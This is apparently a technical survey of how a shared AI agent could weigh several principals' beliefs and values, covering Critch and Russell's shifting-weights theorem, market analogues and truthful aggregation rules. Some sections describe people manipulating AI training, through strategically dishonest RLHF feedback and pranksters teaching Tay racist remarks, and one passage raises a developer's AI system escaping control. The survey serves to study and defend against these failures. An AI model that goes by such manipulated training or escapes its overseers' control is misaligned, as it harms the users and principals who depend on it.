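The "do" means that the calculation takes the agent's past actions as given and leaves out the probabilities the policy assigned to them. A principal therefore gains weight for predicting the agent's observations but not its actions.

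An optimal plan for a single decision-maker takes the best available action after every history, on the understanding that it will also do so later. Applied to the coin problem, this gives the theorem. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, its choice after each history satisfies

$$\pi(\cdot\mid h_i)\in\arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_j w_j\,P_j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\,E_j\big[U_j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big]$$

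Here $\alpha$ is a choice of action, possibly random, and $\pi_{>i}$ is the rest of the plan. The agent uses Alice's beliefs, updated on what it has seen, to estimate how good an action is for her, and does the same for Bob. It then multiplies each estimate by that principal's starting weight and by the probability their prior gave to the observations.

Alice and Bob start with equal weights in the cake example. Observing a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which leaves them with 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green cake reverses the figures, so the recursion produces the colour policy.

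If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the probability factor would be the same for both and would cancel. This would leave Harsanyi's rule with fixed weights, which Critch and Russell derive as a corollary.

By contrast, an agent that updates an averaged prior by Bayes' rule changes only its beliefs. After seeing a red cake, it puts 90% probability on Alice's model of the world but still halves the cake.

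If a history occurs that every principal thought impossible, all the factors are zero, and any action satisfies the condition for ex ante efficiency. A contract would need a separate clause for such cases, for example one requiring the agent to stop and ask.

### Why frozen weights cannot reach the colour policy

Equal weights select the colour policy if the robot uses them once, to compare whole plans before it sees the cake. Freezing the weights means using them again, unchanged, after each observation. Once the robot has seen the cake, Alice and Bob both know the colour, so the robot scores its options as it would under an imposed common prior.

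It therefore halves every cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, gives Bob every cake if her weight is lower, and gives her every cake if it is higher. None of these policies gives both principals 27.

If Alice's weight is exactly one third, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice then gets at most half a cake, which is worth 20 to her, so this can't reach $(27,27)$ either. The same argument applies to Bob when Alice's weight is two thirds. Breaking the tie by colour can still reach a different efficient policy. If the robot halves a red cake and gives Bob a green one, Alice expects 18 and Bob 29, which is one of the corners they could have bargained over.

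If the weights are frozen between one third and two thirds, each principal loses as much as under an imposed prior, which is 7 out of 27 judged by their own prior, or about 26%. The loss grows with their confidence. If each gives their own colour a probability of $c$, the colour policy is worth $30c$ to each, and each loses $30c-20$ when the weights are frozen. This loss is 1 at 70% confidence and 10 at complete certainty, and there is no loss below two thirds. Mongin and the economists who followed him would call the lost gain spurious.

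That objection has much less force when the principals want the same thing. Suppose two firms share a security system that can guard either email or a server each day, and both firms want only to stop attacks. The first firm believes that each attack has a 90% chance of coming by email, and the second believes that it has a 90% chance of coming through the server. With equal frozen weights, guarding either route scores the same, however many attacks come by email. With shifting weights, guarding email scores higher after the first email attack. If most attacks do come by email, the frozen system may leave email unguarded for years.

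Because the firms have the same utilities, shifting the weights here changes only how much each firm's beliefs count, and neither firm loses priority for having predicted badly. A system that averaged the firms' priors and updated the result by Bayes' rule would make the same choices. So the firms could keep fixed weights on their utilities and still learn from experience, provided that the system updates one pooled forecast instead of keeping two separate ones.

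### How fast the weights move

Suppose the robot now serves a cake every day. Alice believes that each cake has a 90% chance of being red, whatever the earlier ones were, and Bob believes the same about green.

| Cakes seen | Weights, Alice to Bob | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One red | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two red | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Three red | 729 to 1 | 99.86% |
| Three red, one green | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

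Each green cake cancels one red cake, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The robot halves a cake only when the counts are equal. If half of all cakes are really red, neither principal forecasts better, but luck still pushes the weights to extremes. The chance that exactly 50 of the first 100 cakes are red is 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the hundredth cake goes entirely to one principal. On average, that cake is worth about 15.4 to each of them, compared with 20 if the robot always halved.

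Mild disagreements also add up. Suppose two principals start with equal weight, and one expects a sensor to raise an alarm on 60% of days while the other expects 50%. If it does so on 219 of 365 days (exactly 60%), the first principal ends the year with more than 1,500 times the other's weight.

Observations can shift the weights even if they don't otherwise matter to anyone. Critch and Russell give the example of a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor would base an important decision on the answer, but it determines whom the holder of the stakes should pay. Similarly, if two firms held different views about sensor noise, their priority over a shared system would change with the noise, unless their contract excluded it.

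Weights that follow predictive success appeal to both principals because each expects to gain weight. In an example Critch uses, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they start with equal weights, Alice's share rises to 82% if the Horsemen appear and falls to 11% if they don't. Based on their own priors, Alice and Bob each expect to hold 75% of the weight tomorrow.

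### What the theorem assumes

The principals must know each other's priors and still disagree after discussion, though Critch allows a slightly weaker condition, a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot mediate. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, he gains weight under the recursion for information that she would have liked to have before signing. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for that information. They could organise the trade by each stating their beliefs as a function of the other's, then looking for a pair of beliefs consistent with both functions. There may be several such pairs, and Critch doesn't say how to choose between them.

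The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers everything and that the principals have no control over it after launch. Real principals live in the same world as their agent and may interfere with it. The model further assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment, which Critch considers highly inappropriate for a machine that others could copy or simulate. He warns that the parties might unwittingly give such a machine a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

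The recursion also does not supply the starting weights, check them against any party's fallback, or break ties between policies with equal scores. When all the points on an edge of the frontier tie, Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves and has a single best point.

The rule works best for disagreements that produce evidence early and often, and some are settled too late for it to help. MIRI, the research institute where Critch was a fellow when he published the theorem, hoped that formal methods of this kind would encourage AI developers to cooperate, and noted that developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how difficult alignment is. Suppose one developer expects a powerful system to escape control and another doesn't. If the first clear evidence is the escape itself, the weights will shift towards the developer who predicted it only when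 the shared agent may no longer be able to do much in response.

### The grid-world experiment

Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows the theorem. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid to reach a goal. In the slippery version, each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

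The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes moves never fail. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery. The agent always sees where it is, so it is uncertain only about the hidden coin, meaning which principal's description of the world is right. Desai and colleagues computed its policy with an approximate method that used 331 possible beliefs about the coin.

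The agent first acted in a world where moves never fail. It set off towards goal 2. Each successful move favoured the first principal, who had given it a probability of 1, while the second had given it 0.8. By frame 9, eight successful moves in a row had multiplied the first principal's relative weight by about six. The agent then turned and went to goal 1.

In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to 0 and could never recover. The agent went to goal 2.

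If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of failure, the failed move would have cut their relative weight to a twentieth of its previous value instead of to zero, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. In the other world, this doubt would have slowed their gains only slightly, with eight successes multiplying the weight by 5.5 instead of 6. Anyone who signs a contract with shifting weights should avoid assigning zero probability to anything that could conceivably happen.

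Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect from the agent at each point on the two routes. They ran 100 simulations from each point in the world that the losing principal believed in and averaged the rewards. In the first run, the second principal's estimate stayed high until frame 9 and dropped sharply when the agent turned. In the other run, the first principal's estimate collapsed as soon as the weight reached 0.

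The experiment confirms that a program can carry out the recursion and that the result looks like the settling of a bet, but the theorem already guaranteed most of that. The experimenters invented the beliefs and goals instead of taking them from real people, and they ran no agent with frozen weights for comparison. The most useful finding for someone designing a contract is how suddenly a losing principal's prospects can change, because the agent's visible behaviour may give no warning while the weights are moving.

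### Markets that reward good forecasts

Economists had already found the same recursion in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, describe traders who disagree about how likely two states are and can buy assets that pay out in only one of them. Traders with logarithmic utility spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and divide the rest between the assets in proportion to their own probabilities. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are Alice's and Bob's wealth and state $s$ occurs, then

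$$\frac{W_A'}{W_B'}=\frac{P_A(s)}{P_B(s)}\cdot\frac{W_A}{W_B}$$

provided that they are equally patient. Wealth in this market changes exactly as the weights do in a shared agent. Asset prices are an average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, so they move like the forecasts of someone updating by Bayes' rule.

If exactly one trader has the true probabilities, that trader's share of total wealth approaches 100%. If nobody does, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth eventually holds nearly all the wealth, and prices settle on that trader's mistaken beliefs. Similarly, a shared agent that reweights fixed priors does no better in the long run than its best principal. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows, however, that when traders naively learn from prices, prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader. Principals might gain in a similar way if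 they revised their forecasts in light of a pooled forecast.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in any Pareto optimal allocation, beliefs and discount factors alone determine which consumers survive in the long run. A discount factor is the value of a benefit received next year as a fraction of its value if received now. Suppose the true probability of a state is 60%. Alice believes it is 60% and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob believes it is 50% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Bob's patience outweighs his error, so Alice's consumption goes to zero in the long run.

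An efficient shared agent also gives more weight over time to the more patient principal, because each principal's discounting is part of their utility function. Even if Alice and Bob predicted equally well, after 30 years an efficient agent would give Bob's benefits about 2.5 times as much weight relative to Alice's as it did at the start. A firm that shares an agent with a more patient state should expect to lose influence over the agent's later decisions, even if the firm never makes a bad forecast.

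Bob loses everything after one red cake because the robot has only three options. In the market model, a loser's share shrinks gradually because traders value each unit of consumption more as they have less of it. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere, and each principal's utility were the logarithm of their share, each would get a share equal to their weight. Bob would then get 10% after a red cake.

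Blume and Easley show that market selection can also fail in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) find that differences in which assets each trader may hold affect prices and the division of consumption, and they examine what this means for survival.

### The case for restricting the bets

Blume and Easley later joined three other economists to ask whether such markets should be restricted. *A case for incomplete markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual defence of free trade is less compelling when people trade because their beliefs differ. An earlier working paper (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of the cake example, in an economy where the only question is who consumes how much. A division that is efficient under the true probabilities keeps the traders' weights constant across every course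 of events, whatever those probabilities are. When traders disagree, an ex ante efficient division must change the weights, so it is inefficient under every possible truth, as long as both traders consume something.

In one of their simulations, two traders face two equally likely states. The first knows this, but the second thinks one state has a probability of 55%. Over 100 periods, the second trader's consumption falls on average from 49.3% to 43.2% of the total. Compared with a market where both know the truth, the loss is equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

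The losing trader blames the decline on bad luck and still expects to prosper, even to end up with everything. Bob would react to a run of red cakes in the same way. After three of them, his weight falls to 1 in 730, but by his own prior he expects to regain equal weight after about four more cakes. The first principal in the grid world could not expect to recover after the failed move, because a weight of 0 stays at 0. Where the weights stay above 0, a losing principal may stay loyal longer through many small decisions than after one large one, although that loyalty depends on a forecast that keeps failing.

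Blume and colleagues then compare several restrictions. A borrowing limit caps how much a trader can lose, and a transaction tax slows the losses. The strictest design allows only saving and borrowing through a risk-free bond. For each design, they find the worse-off trader's welfare in the worst case when the traders' beliefs can range from 45% to 55%. That welfare is −2 in the benchmark, where both traders know the states are equally likely.

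| Market | Worst case if the true probability is 50% | Worst case if it is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −2.139 | −2.545 |
| Borrowing limit of two years' average income | −2.083 | −2.121 |
| Transaction tax with a loose borrowing limit | −2.079 | −2.234 |
| Risk-free bond only | −2.011 | −2.084 |

In the last column, moving from the unrestricted market to the borrowing limit is worth a permanent 20% rise in consumption. The best borrowing limit in the example is 36% of a year's income, slightly more than the 33% that traders who shared the same beliefs would want to borrow for insurance. Blume and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration. The ranking also depends on their focus on worst cases, and the unrestricted market does better than the bond when everybody's beliefs are within a point of the truth.

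### Floors under the weights

A shared agent could have a similar safeguard, a floor, which is a minimum share of the weight that each principal keeps however badly they predict. The floor is only analogous to the borrowing limit, because Blume and colleagues studied traders, and principals cannot borrow weight. The table assumes a cake that the robot can cut anywhere, logarithmic utilities and equal starting weights, which keep the arithmetic simple. For each design, it gives the guaranteed share of the cake that a principal would find equally good.

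| Floor | Shares of the better and worse predictor | Value to each by their own prior | Value to each if red and green are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 10% | 72% | 30% |
| 20% | 80%, 20% | 70% | 40% |
| 30% | 70%, 30% | 64% | 46% |
| 40% | 60%, 40% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% (frozen) | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

A floor of 20% doubles the loser's share, and each principal expects to give up less than three points under their own prior. That expected loss grows faster as the floor rises above 20%. Two principals who want most of the gain from betting, but don't want to risk being left with almost nothing, could reasonably start negotiating at about 20%.

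With the original three options, a floor works much less smoothly, because any floor below one third leaves the colour policy unchanged and any floor above it makes the robot halve every cake. Alice and Bob could compromise through a lottery instead. If the robot drew lots before seeing the cake, with a 50% chance of halving it, and committed to the result, each would expect 23.5, and by their own priors the chance of getting nothing would fall from 10% to 5%.

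The contract must also say whether the floor applies to the robot's record or only to its actions. Suppose the floor is 10% and the robot has seen ten red cakes in a row. If it keeps the full record and applies the floor only when it acts, Bob needs ten green cakes to regain equal weight. If the floor applies to the record itself, the ratio between the two principals' weights never exceeds 9 to 1, and a single green cake makes them equal again. The second version lets an unlucky principal recover quickly, but it also discards most of the evidence about who predicts well.

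Another option is to slow the shift, as the transaction tax does. If the agent used the square root of each probability, three red cakes would move the weights to 27 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. This delays the loser's decline but doesn't limit it. It also wouldn't have helped the first principal in the grid world, because the square root of zero is zero. A floor would have kept some weight on that principal's goal after the failed move.

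The principals could also restrict which observations count, much as the bond-only market removes bets on particular states. Two firms might let their weights depend only on how well each firm predicts actual attacks. They would then settle only the bets they had meant to make, and a year of sensor noise would not change their weights.

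## Misreporting under each rule, and the price of truthful rules

A floor under the weights protects a principal who predicted badly, but not one whose partner lied about their prior at the start. All the rules rely on utilities, beliefs or fallbacks that only the principals can supply, and each rewards some kind of lie. The cake and reform figures below are this report's own calculations.

### Lies about values

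The simplest lie under frozen weights is to inflate the scale of one's utilities. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, Bob gets every cake by multiplying all his reported utilities by any number above 2. Alice can respond by inflating hers, and the escalation has no natural stopping point.

Relative utilitarianism prevents this by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Principals can still lie about how much they value outcomes between their best and worst. Suppose again that the robot can bake Bob a tart, worth 15 to him, whenever Alice gets the whole cake. If Bob is honest, the robot gives Alice the cake and bakes him the tart, so he gets 15. If he claims the tart is worth less than 10, the robot halves the cake, and he gets 20. Alice drops from 30 to 20, and she can't check how much Bob likes tarts.

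The same lie works under the Nash solution, but Bob gains nothing from it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which halves the cake anyway.

### Lies about beliefs

Averaging priors gives principals a reason to exaggerate their beliefs, even when they want the same thing. For example, the reform is worthwhile for both Alice and Bob if state A is more than 70% likely. Their honest beliefs of 80% and 55% average 67.5%, so the status quo stands. If Alice reports 90%, the average rises to 72.5% and the reform goes ahead.

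Bob can undo this by reporting anything below 50%. The safest report for Alice is 100% and for Bob 0%, which gives an average of 50% and keeps the status quo. If everybody in a larger group does this, the average equals the share of principals who favour the reform, so the rule becomes a vote that needs a 70% majority. The vote loses information about how confident people are. If two principals honestly report beliefs of 99% and 65%, the average is 82% and the reform passes, but it fails if they report 100% and 0% instead.

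Geometric averaging is easier to manipulate in this example. Alice needs to report only 82% to get the reform. If Bob reports 0%, he rules out state A unless Alice reports 100%. In that case, both states get a probability of zero and the rule gives no answer.

Dominance rules make it easy to block a decision. Suppose that under a different reform, Bob loses 10 in either state, while Alice gains 40 in state A and loses 60 in state B. The total is again +30 or −70. Alice puts 80% on state A and Bob's true belief is 75%, so the expected total is positive under every average of their beliefs, and the reform is belief-neutral superior with equal weights. But Bob, who would lose from the reform, can block it by reporting 69%. The expected total is then negative under one of the reasonable beliefs, so the rule can't rank the two options and the status quo stays.

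One such report is enough, however large the group. If nine other principals all reported 80% and the totals were the same, Bob could still block the reform with his 69%. Under a plain average of the ten beliefs, he couldn't block it even by reporting 0%, because the average would still be 72%.

If the group may use only probabilities that every principal considers possible, a principal can gain by pretending to be more certain than they are. Suppose Alice's honest range for the probability of a red cake is 40% to 95% and Bob's is 5% to 60%, so their ranges overlap from 40% to 60%. If Alice instead reports 59% to 95%, the group can use only 59% to 60%.

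### Bluffing in a bargain

Both bargaining solutions give cautious people less, so a cautious person gains by pretending to be bold. In 1979 Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two people who divide a single good and can misstate their attitudes to risk, but can't claim to enjoy it. They showed that each person does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever their real attitude. In the pie example, this lie raises the cautious person's share from 33% under the Nash solution, or 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky, to 50%, which many people would think fairer than the division from honest reports. In 1981 Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods and found that lying can lead to the same division as a market in which both people have equal budgets.

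Misreporting a fallback can do more damage. Suppose Alice and Bob bargain before they see the cake, and each would get nothing without a deal. If both report this truthfully, the Nash bargain is $(27,27)$. If Alice claims that she could secure 25 on her own, the bargain moves to $(29,18)$. If Bob lies too and each claims a fallback of 28, no policy satisfies both claims, so they get neither the robot nor the cake.

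Alice can also misreport her beliefs in a bargain. If both fallbacks are 0 and she reports a 50% probability of red instead of 90%, the Nash solution gives her 28.5 and Bob 20.3, measured by their true priors.

### Hedging under shifting weights

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gains by reporting 50% for red, even though shifting weights reward good predictions. A red cake then moves the weights to 5 to 1 in her favour, and she still gets all of it. A green cake moves them to 9 to 5 in Bob's favour, which leaves Alice with 36% of the weight, so the robot halves the cake. By their true priors, Alice expects $0.9\times30+0.1\times20=29$ and Bob expects $0.9\times20=18$.

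Bob can tell the same lie. Each cell below gives Alice's expected utility and then Bob's, by their true priors.

| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice is better off reporting 50%, and the same is true of Bob. If both lie, they get 20 each, the same as with equal frozen weights, so they lose the whole gain from letting the weights shift. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. Alice doesn't need to be precise, because any report between 20% and 55% works against an honest Bob.

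Reporting her true belief maximizes the expected logarithm of Alice's weight relative to Bob's, so honesty would be best if she cared only about that. But she cares about cake, and after a red cake an honest report gives her 90% of the weight when anything over two thirds would be enough. By understating her confidence, she gives up weight she doesn't need and keeps some for the case where she is wrong.

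The effect doesn't depend on the robot having only three options. Suppose it can cut the cake anywhere and each principal's utility is the logarithm of their share. If Bob is honest, Alice does best to report about 63%. This makes the arrangement as good for her as a guaranteed 77% of the cake, up from 72% if both were honest, while Bob's equivalent falls from 72% to 60%. If each chooses the best reply to the other, both report 75% and both end up at 67%. Seeing one cake then moves the weights to 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, just as it would if the robot used the square root of honestly reported probabilities. Principals who deliberately slow the shift may therefore get the same result that strategic reporting would have produced, though they might then hedge their reports further.

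Traders have a similar incentive to misreport. In *Diverse Beliefs*, Brown and Rogers (2008) study a market for one risky asset in which traders may misstate their beliefs about its average payoff. Each trader does best by moving their stated belief towards the market price. Suppose two equally cautious and equally confident traders expect payoffs of 110 and 90. They will state 105 and 95, and the price will stay at 100. They will trade half as much as they would if both were honest, and each will gain a quarter less from trading.

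Brown and Rogers prove that this pretence never benefits all the traders, and they report examples in which all of them lose. The distortion shrinks as the number of traders grows, so a shared agent with two principals is close to the worst case. With ten equal traders, each moves only a tenth of the way to the price, and the loss is about 1%.

Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals know each other's priors would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If Bob knew that Alice really believed 90%, he would recognise her 50% as false and could refuse to sign, but he still couldn't prove to a court or to the robot that it was false.

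### Medians

Using the median report instead of the average removes the reward for exaggeration. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes an experiment that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. No participant could have moved the median towards their own guess by lying. Anyone who thought the median too high had already guessed below it, and an even lower guess would not have changed it.

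This result covers beliefs, unlike most work on truthful rules. Suppose a third principal, Carol, joins the shared reform and puts 72% on state A. The median of 80%, 55% and 72% is 72%, so the reform goes ahead, and Bob can't stop it even by reporting 0%. The average is 69%, which would keep the status quo, but Alice could get the reform through by reporting 90%.

With only two principals, there is no middle report. Dietrich and List mention several ways to extend the median to even-sized groups, such as always taking the lower value or choosing between the two at random. Taking the lower value lets either Alice or Bob block the reform, and taking the higher lets either push it through.

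Alice and Bob could instead add a third estimate that neither controls, such as the agent's own forecast. If the agent forecast 75%, the median would be 75% and the reform would pass. If it forecast 95%, the median would be Alice's 80%. The median would always lie between the two principals' reports, and neither could move it closer to their own belief by lying. The arrangement is only as trustworthy as the agent's forecast, so both would have to be sure that the other hadn't influenced its training.

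Non-manipulability here means that nobody can pull the group's estimate towards their sincere belief by misreporting. A principal who loses from the reform in either state, as Bob does in the blocking example, wants a low estimate whatever he believes. Under the median he still has a reason to misreport, but he can lower the estimate only as far as the next report down.

The method also fails when several estimates have to fit together. Dietrich and List prove that with three or more linked quantities, no rule can be non-manipulable, always produce consistent estimates, and treat both the people and the competing sets of estimates even-handedly. A security system that faces attacks through email, a server or a laptop has this problem, because the three probabilities must add up to 100%.

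| | Email | Server | Laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second firm | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third firm | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

Scaling the medians so that they sum to 100% would make each firm's report on one route affect the results for the other routes, and firms could exploit that. Medians are therefore safest for single yes-or-no questions, such as whether state A will occur.

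### Several people teaching one robot

Research on truthful AI systems has dealt mainly with values, and it starts from a discouraging theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a deterministic procedure can lead to three or more outcomes and gives everybody a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person dictates the result.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applied the theorem to robots that learn what people want by watching them. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which it doesn't know at first. When there is only one person, they want the robot to learn their true utility. With several people, the robot maximises a combination of their utilities, such as the sum, and each person wants their own utility to have more influence.

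The researchers tested this in a small simulated grid with two people and one robot. The robot pooled the two people's demonstrations, inferred a single reward function to explain them, and acted on it. When the two people had similar goals, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When their goals differed, the best demonstration the researchers found for the second person was misleading.

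The second person calculates their lie the same way Alice does against an averaged prior. The robot matches the average of the two demonstrations, so the second person demonstrates twice what they want minus what the first person showed. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can find such a lie quickly, so principals can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to keep each other honest.

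Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two vote for this person's second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average to this person. Voting for the second choice guarantees 0.4, so this person gains by lying. A *collegial* mechanism is meant to discourage lying by having the robot learn from work that matters to the people doing it, so that they lose something by lying.

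Now suppose each person receives the group's result and also, once, the option they voted for. An honest vote then yields $0.5+0.33=0.83$ and a lie yields $0.4+0.4=0.8$. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, over all possible utilities that sum to 1, the share of voters who could ever gain by lying falls from one third to one ninth. If the direct consequences matter enough, nobody gains by lying under any mechanism. In their simulated grid, the second person became honest once the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's later behaviour.

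That figure suggests how demanding the method is. A powerful shared agent would probably matter far more to its principals than any demonstration they could give beforehand. The idea might still help an agent infer its principals' beliefs, which neither paper covers. For example, an agent could infer a firm's real forecast from how it spends its own security budget, since distorting this spending would leave the firm exposed.

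Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay to illustrate what happens when lying has no consequences. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay to make racist remarks on Twitter. Fickinger and colleagues suggest this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive examples would have had consequences for the people who wrote them.

Even honest demonstrations reveal only what each person likes best. Alice and Bob would each show the robot how to hand over the whole cake, so it wouldn't learn that both value half a cake at 20. Fickinger and colleagues let people take turns choosing actions but reward each choice only the first time a person makes it, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. The best option is then at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times as good as the robot's choice, where $M$ is the number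 of options.

### Dishonest feedback to language models

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it.

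The Borda count rewards people who rank a strong rival to their favorite last. Suppose Alice prefers answer X to Y to Z, and Bob prefers Y to X to Z. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, X and Y tie on 3 points. If Alice puts Y last, X wins. If Bob also puts X last, all three answers get 2 points, and Z, which both of them like least, ties for first place.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse lies of this kind in a more general model. In one of their examples, the first answer is worth a half to each of two people, and the second is worth three quarters to one person and nothing to the other. If both report honestly, training that maximises the sum of their utilities picks the first answer. If the person who favours the second answer pretends to dislike whatever the other person likes, the reported total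 for the first answer drops from 1 to a half, and the second answer wins.

A single dishonest person can provably make one existing training method almost as bad as possible by overstating a preference about some feature of the answers that nobody really cares about. Strategyproof methods, under which nobody gains by misreporting, can also perform badly. A proof using Gibbard's theorem shows that with $k$ people, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total utility in the worst case, which is a half for two people and a tenth for ten.

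Their method, the *pessimistic median*, gives up a little truthfulness to avoid that loss. It uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much they care about each feature of an answer, and calculates how uncertain that estimate is. It takes the median across people for each feature, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians the data allow.

If there are $d$ features and each person makes $n$ comparisons, nobody can gain more than roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, provided that the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The method's shortfall from the best total utility is at most about

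$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term shrinks as people make more comparisons, but doubling the number of people requires four times as many from each to keep it level. The first term depends only on the number of people. The guarantee is therefore useful for a company that collects feedback from thousands of people, but not for two states, however many comparisons they make.

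The method also needs policies that can vary every feature independently. If the features are the sizes of Alice's and Bob's slices, the cake doesn't satisfy this condition, because a large slice for one rules out a large slice for the other. So the guarantee doesn't cover the most basic dispute between principals, over who gets what. Kleine Buening and colleagues deal only with values, and they support the method with proofs but report no experiments in the main text.

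### What truthful division costs

Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* that if principals divide resources by maximising the product of their utilities, none of them can more than double their own utility by lying. This result assumes that each principal's utility is the total value of the pieces they receive, and that everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree.

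A group can remove the temptation to misreport entirely if it is willing to discard some of what it is dividing. In *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) designed a rule called *partial allocation*, under which honesty is always best. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) explains that the rule starts from the division that maximises the product of utilities. Each person then keeps a fraction of their share, and the rule discards the rest. The fraction is the product of everybody else's utilities in that division, divided by what that product would be if the person weren't there.

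If $v_j(x)$ is the value of division $x$ to person $j$, $x^*$ is the division with the largest product, and $x^{-A}$ is the one the others would have without Alice, she ends up with

$$v_A(x^*)\times\frac{\prod_{j\neq A}v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j\neq A}v_j(x^{-A})}$$

Alice can't affect the denominator. The numerator is the product of everyone's utilities, including her own true utility. The rule is designed to maximise this product when given honest reports, so Alice does best by reporting honestly.

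Cole and colleagues prove that partial allocation leaves everyone with at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of what the Nash division would have given them, and that no truthful rule can guarantee everyone more than half. Bei and colleagues extend partial allocation to a range of compromises for dividing several uniform goods, such as computing time and storage.

| Most that lying can multiply a person's utility by | Guaranteed fraction of the Nash value | Limit for any deterministic rule |
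|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 | 61% | 71% |
| 1 (fully truthful) | 37% | 50% |

The waste is greatest when principals want the same things. If two principals have identical tastes, the Nash division gives each half of everything, and partial allocation lets each keep only half of that. With ten such principals, each keeps 39% of their Nash share. In these cases, dividing everything equally would also be truthful and would waste nothing. For two principals, Cole and colleagues combined partial allocation with a simpler rule, using whichever gives the higher total. The combination is still truthful, and *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* reports that it achieves at least two thirds of the best possible total.

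These theorems are about values, but they also apply to beliefs in one special case. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, each principal's utility equals their share, and both fallbacks are 0. Red cake and green cake then act as two goods. Alice values the red at 0.9 and the green at 0.1, and Bob values the red at 0.1 and the green at 0.9. Misreporting a probability is then the same as misreporting a value, so the theorems' guarantees still apply.

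| Rule | Alice's expected share, by her true prior | Bob's expected share, by his true prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, both honest | 90% | 90% |
| Nash, Alice claims that red has a probability of 11% | 94% | 51% |
| Partial allocation, both honest | 81% | 81% |
| Always halving | 50% | 50% |

Alice gets all of a red cake and 44% of a green one by pretending to agree with Bob almost completely. She gains only 4 points, but Bob loses 39. Partial allocation prevents this misreporting by giving the winner nine tenths of the cake and throwing the rest away. Alice and Bob both still expect far more than they would from halving the cake.

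The robot must actually discard that tenth, because if Alice and Bob expect to persuade it to share the leftovers, they may again gain by lying. Cole and colleagues point out that the discarded resources play the same role as payments in rules that use money. Firms might therefore prefer to charge each other a fee for influence. States that share a security system may have no acceptable currency for such a fee, and they would have to commit to wasting part of what the system could do for them.

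## Control and consent once the agent is running

Every aggregation rule depends on the principals keeping to their agreement after launch. Partial allocation, for example, works only if they really let the robot throw cake away. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals no longer control the agent by then, but real principals hold passwords, pay for the servers and can go to court. A principal who is doing badly may therefore be able to stop the agent, and may have good reason to.

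### Who can stop the agent

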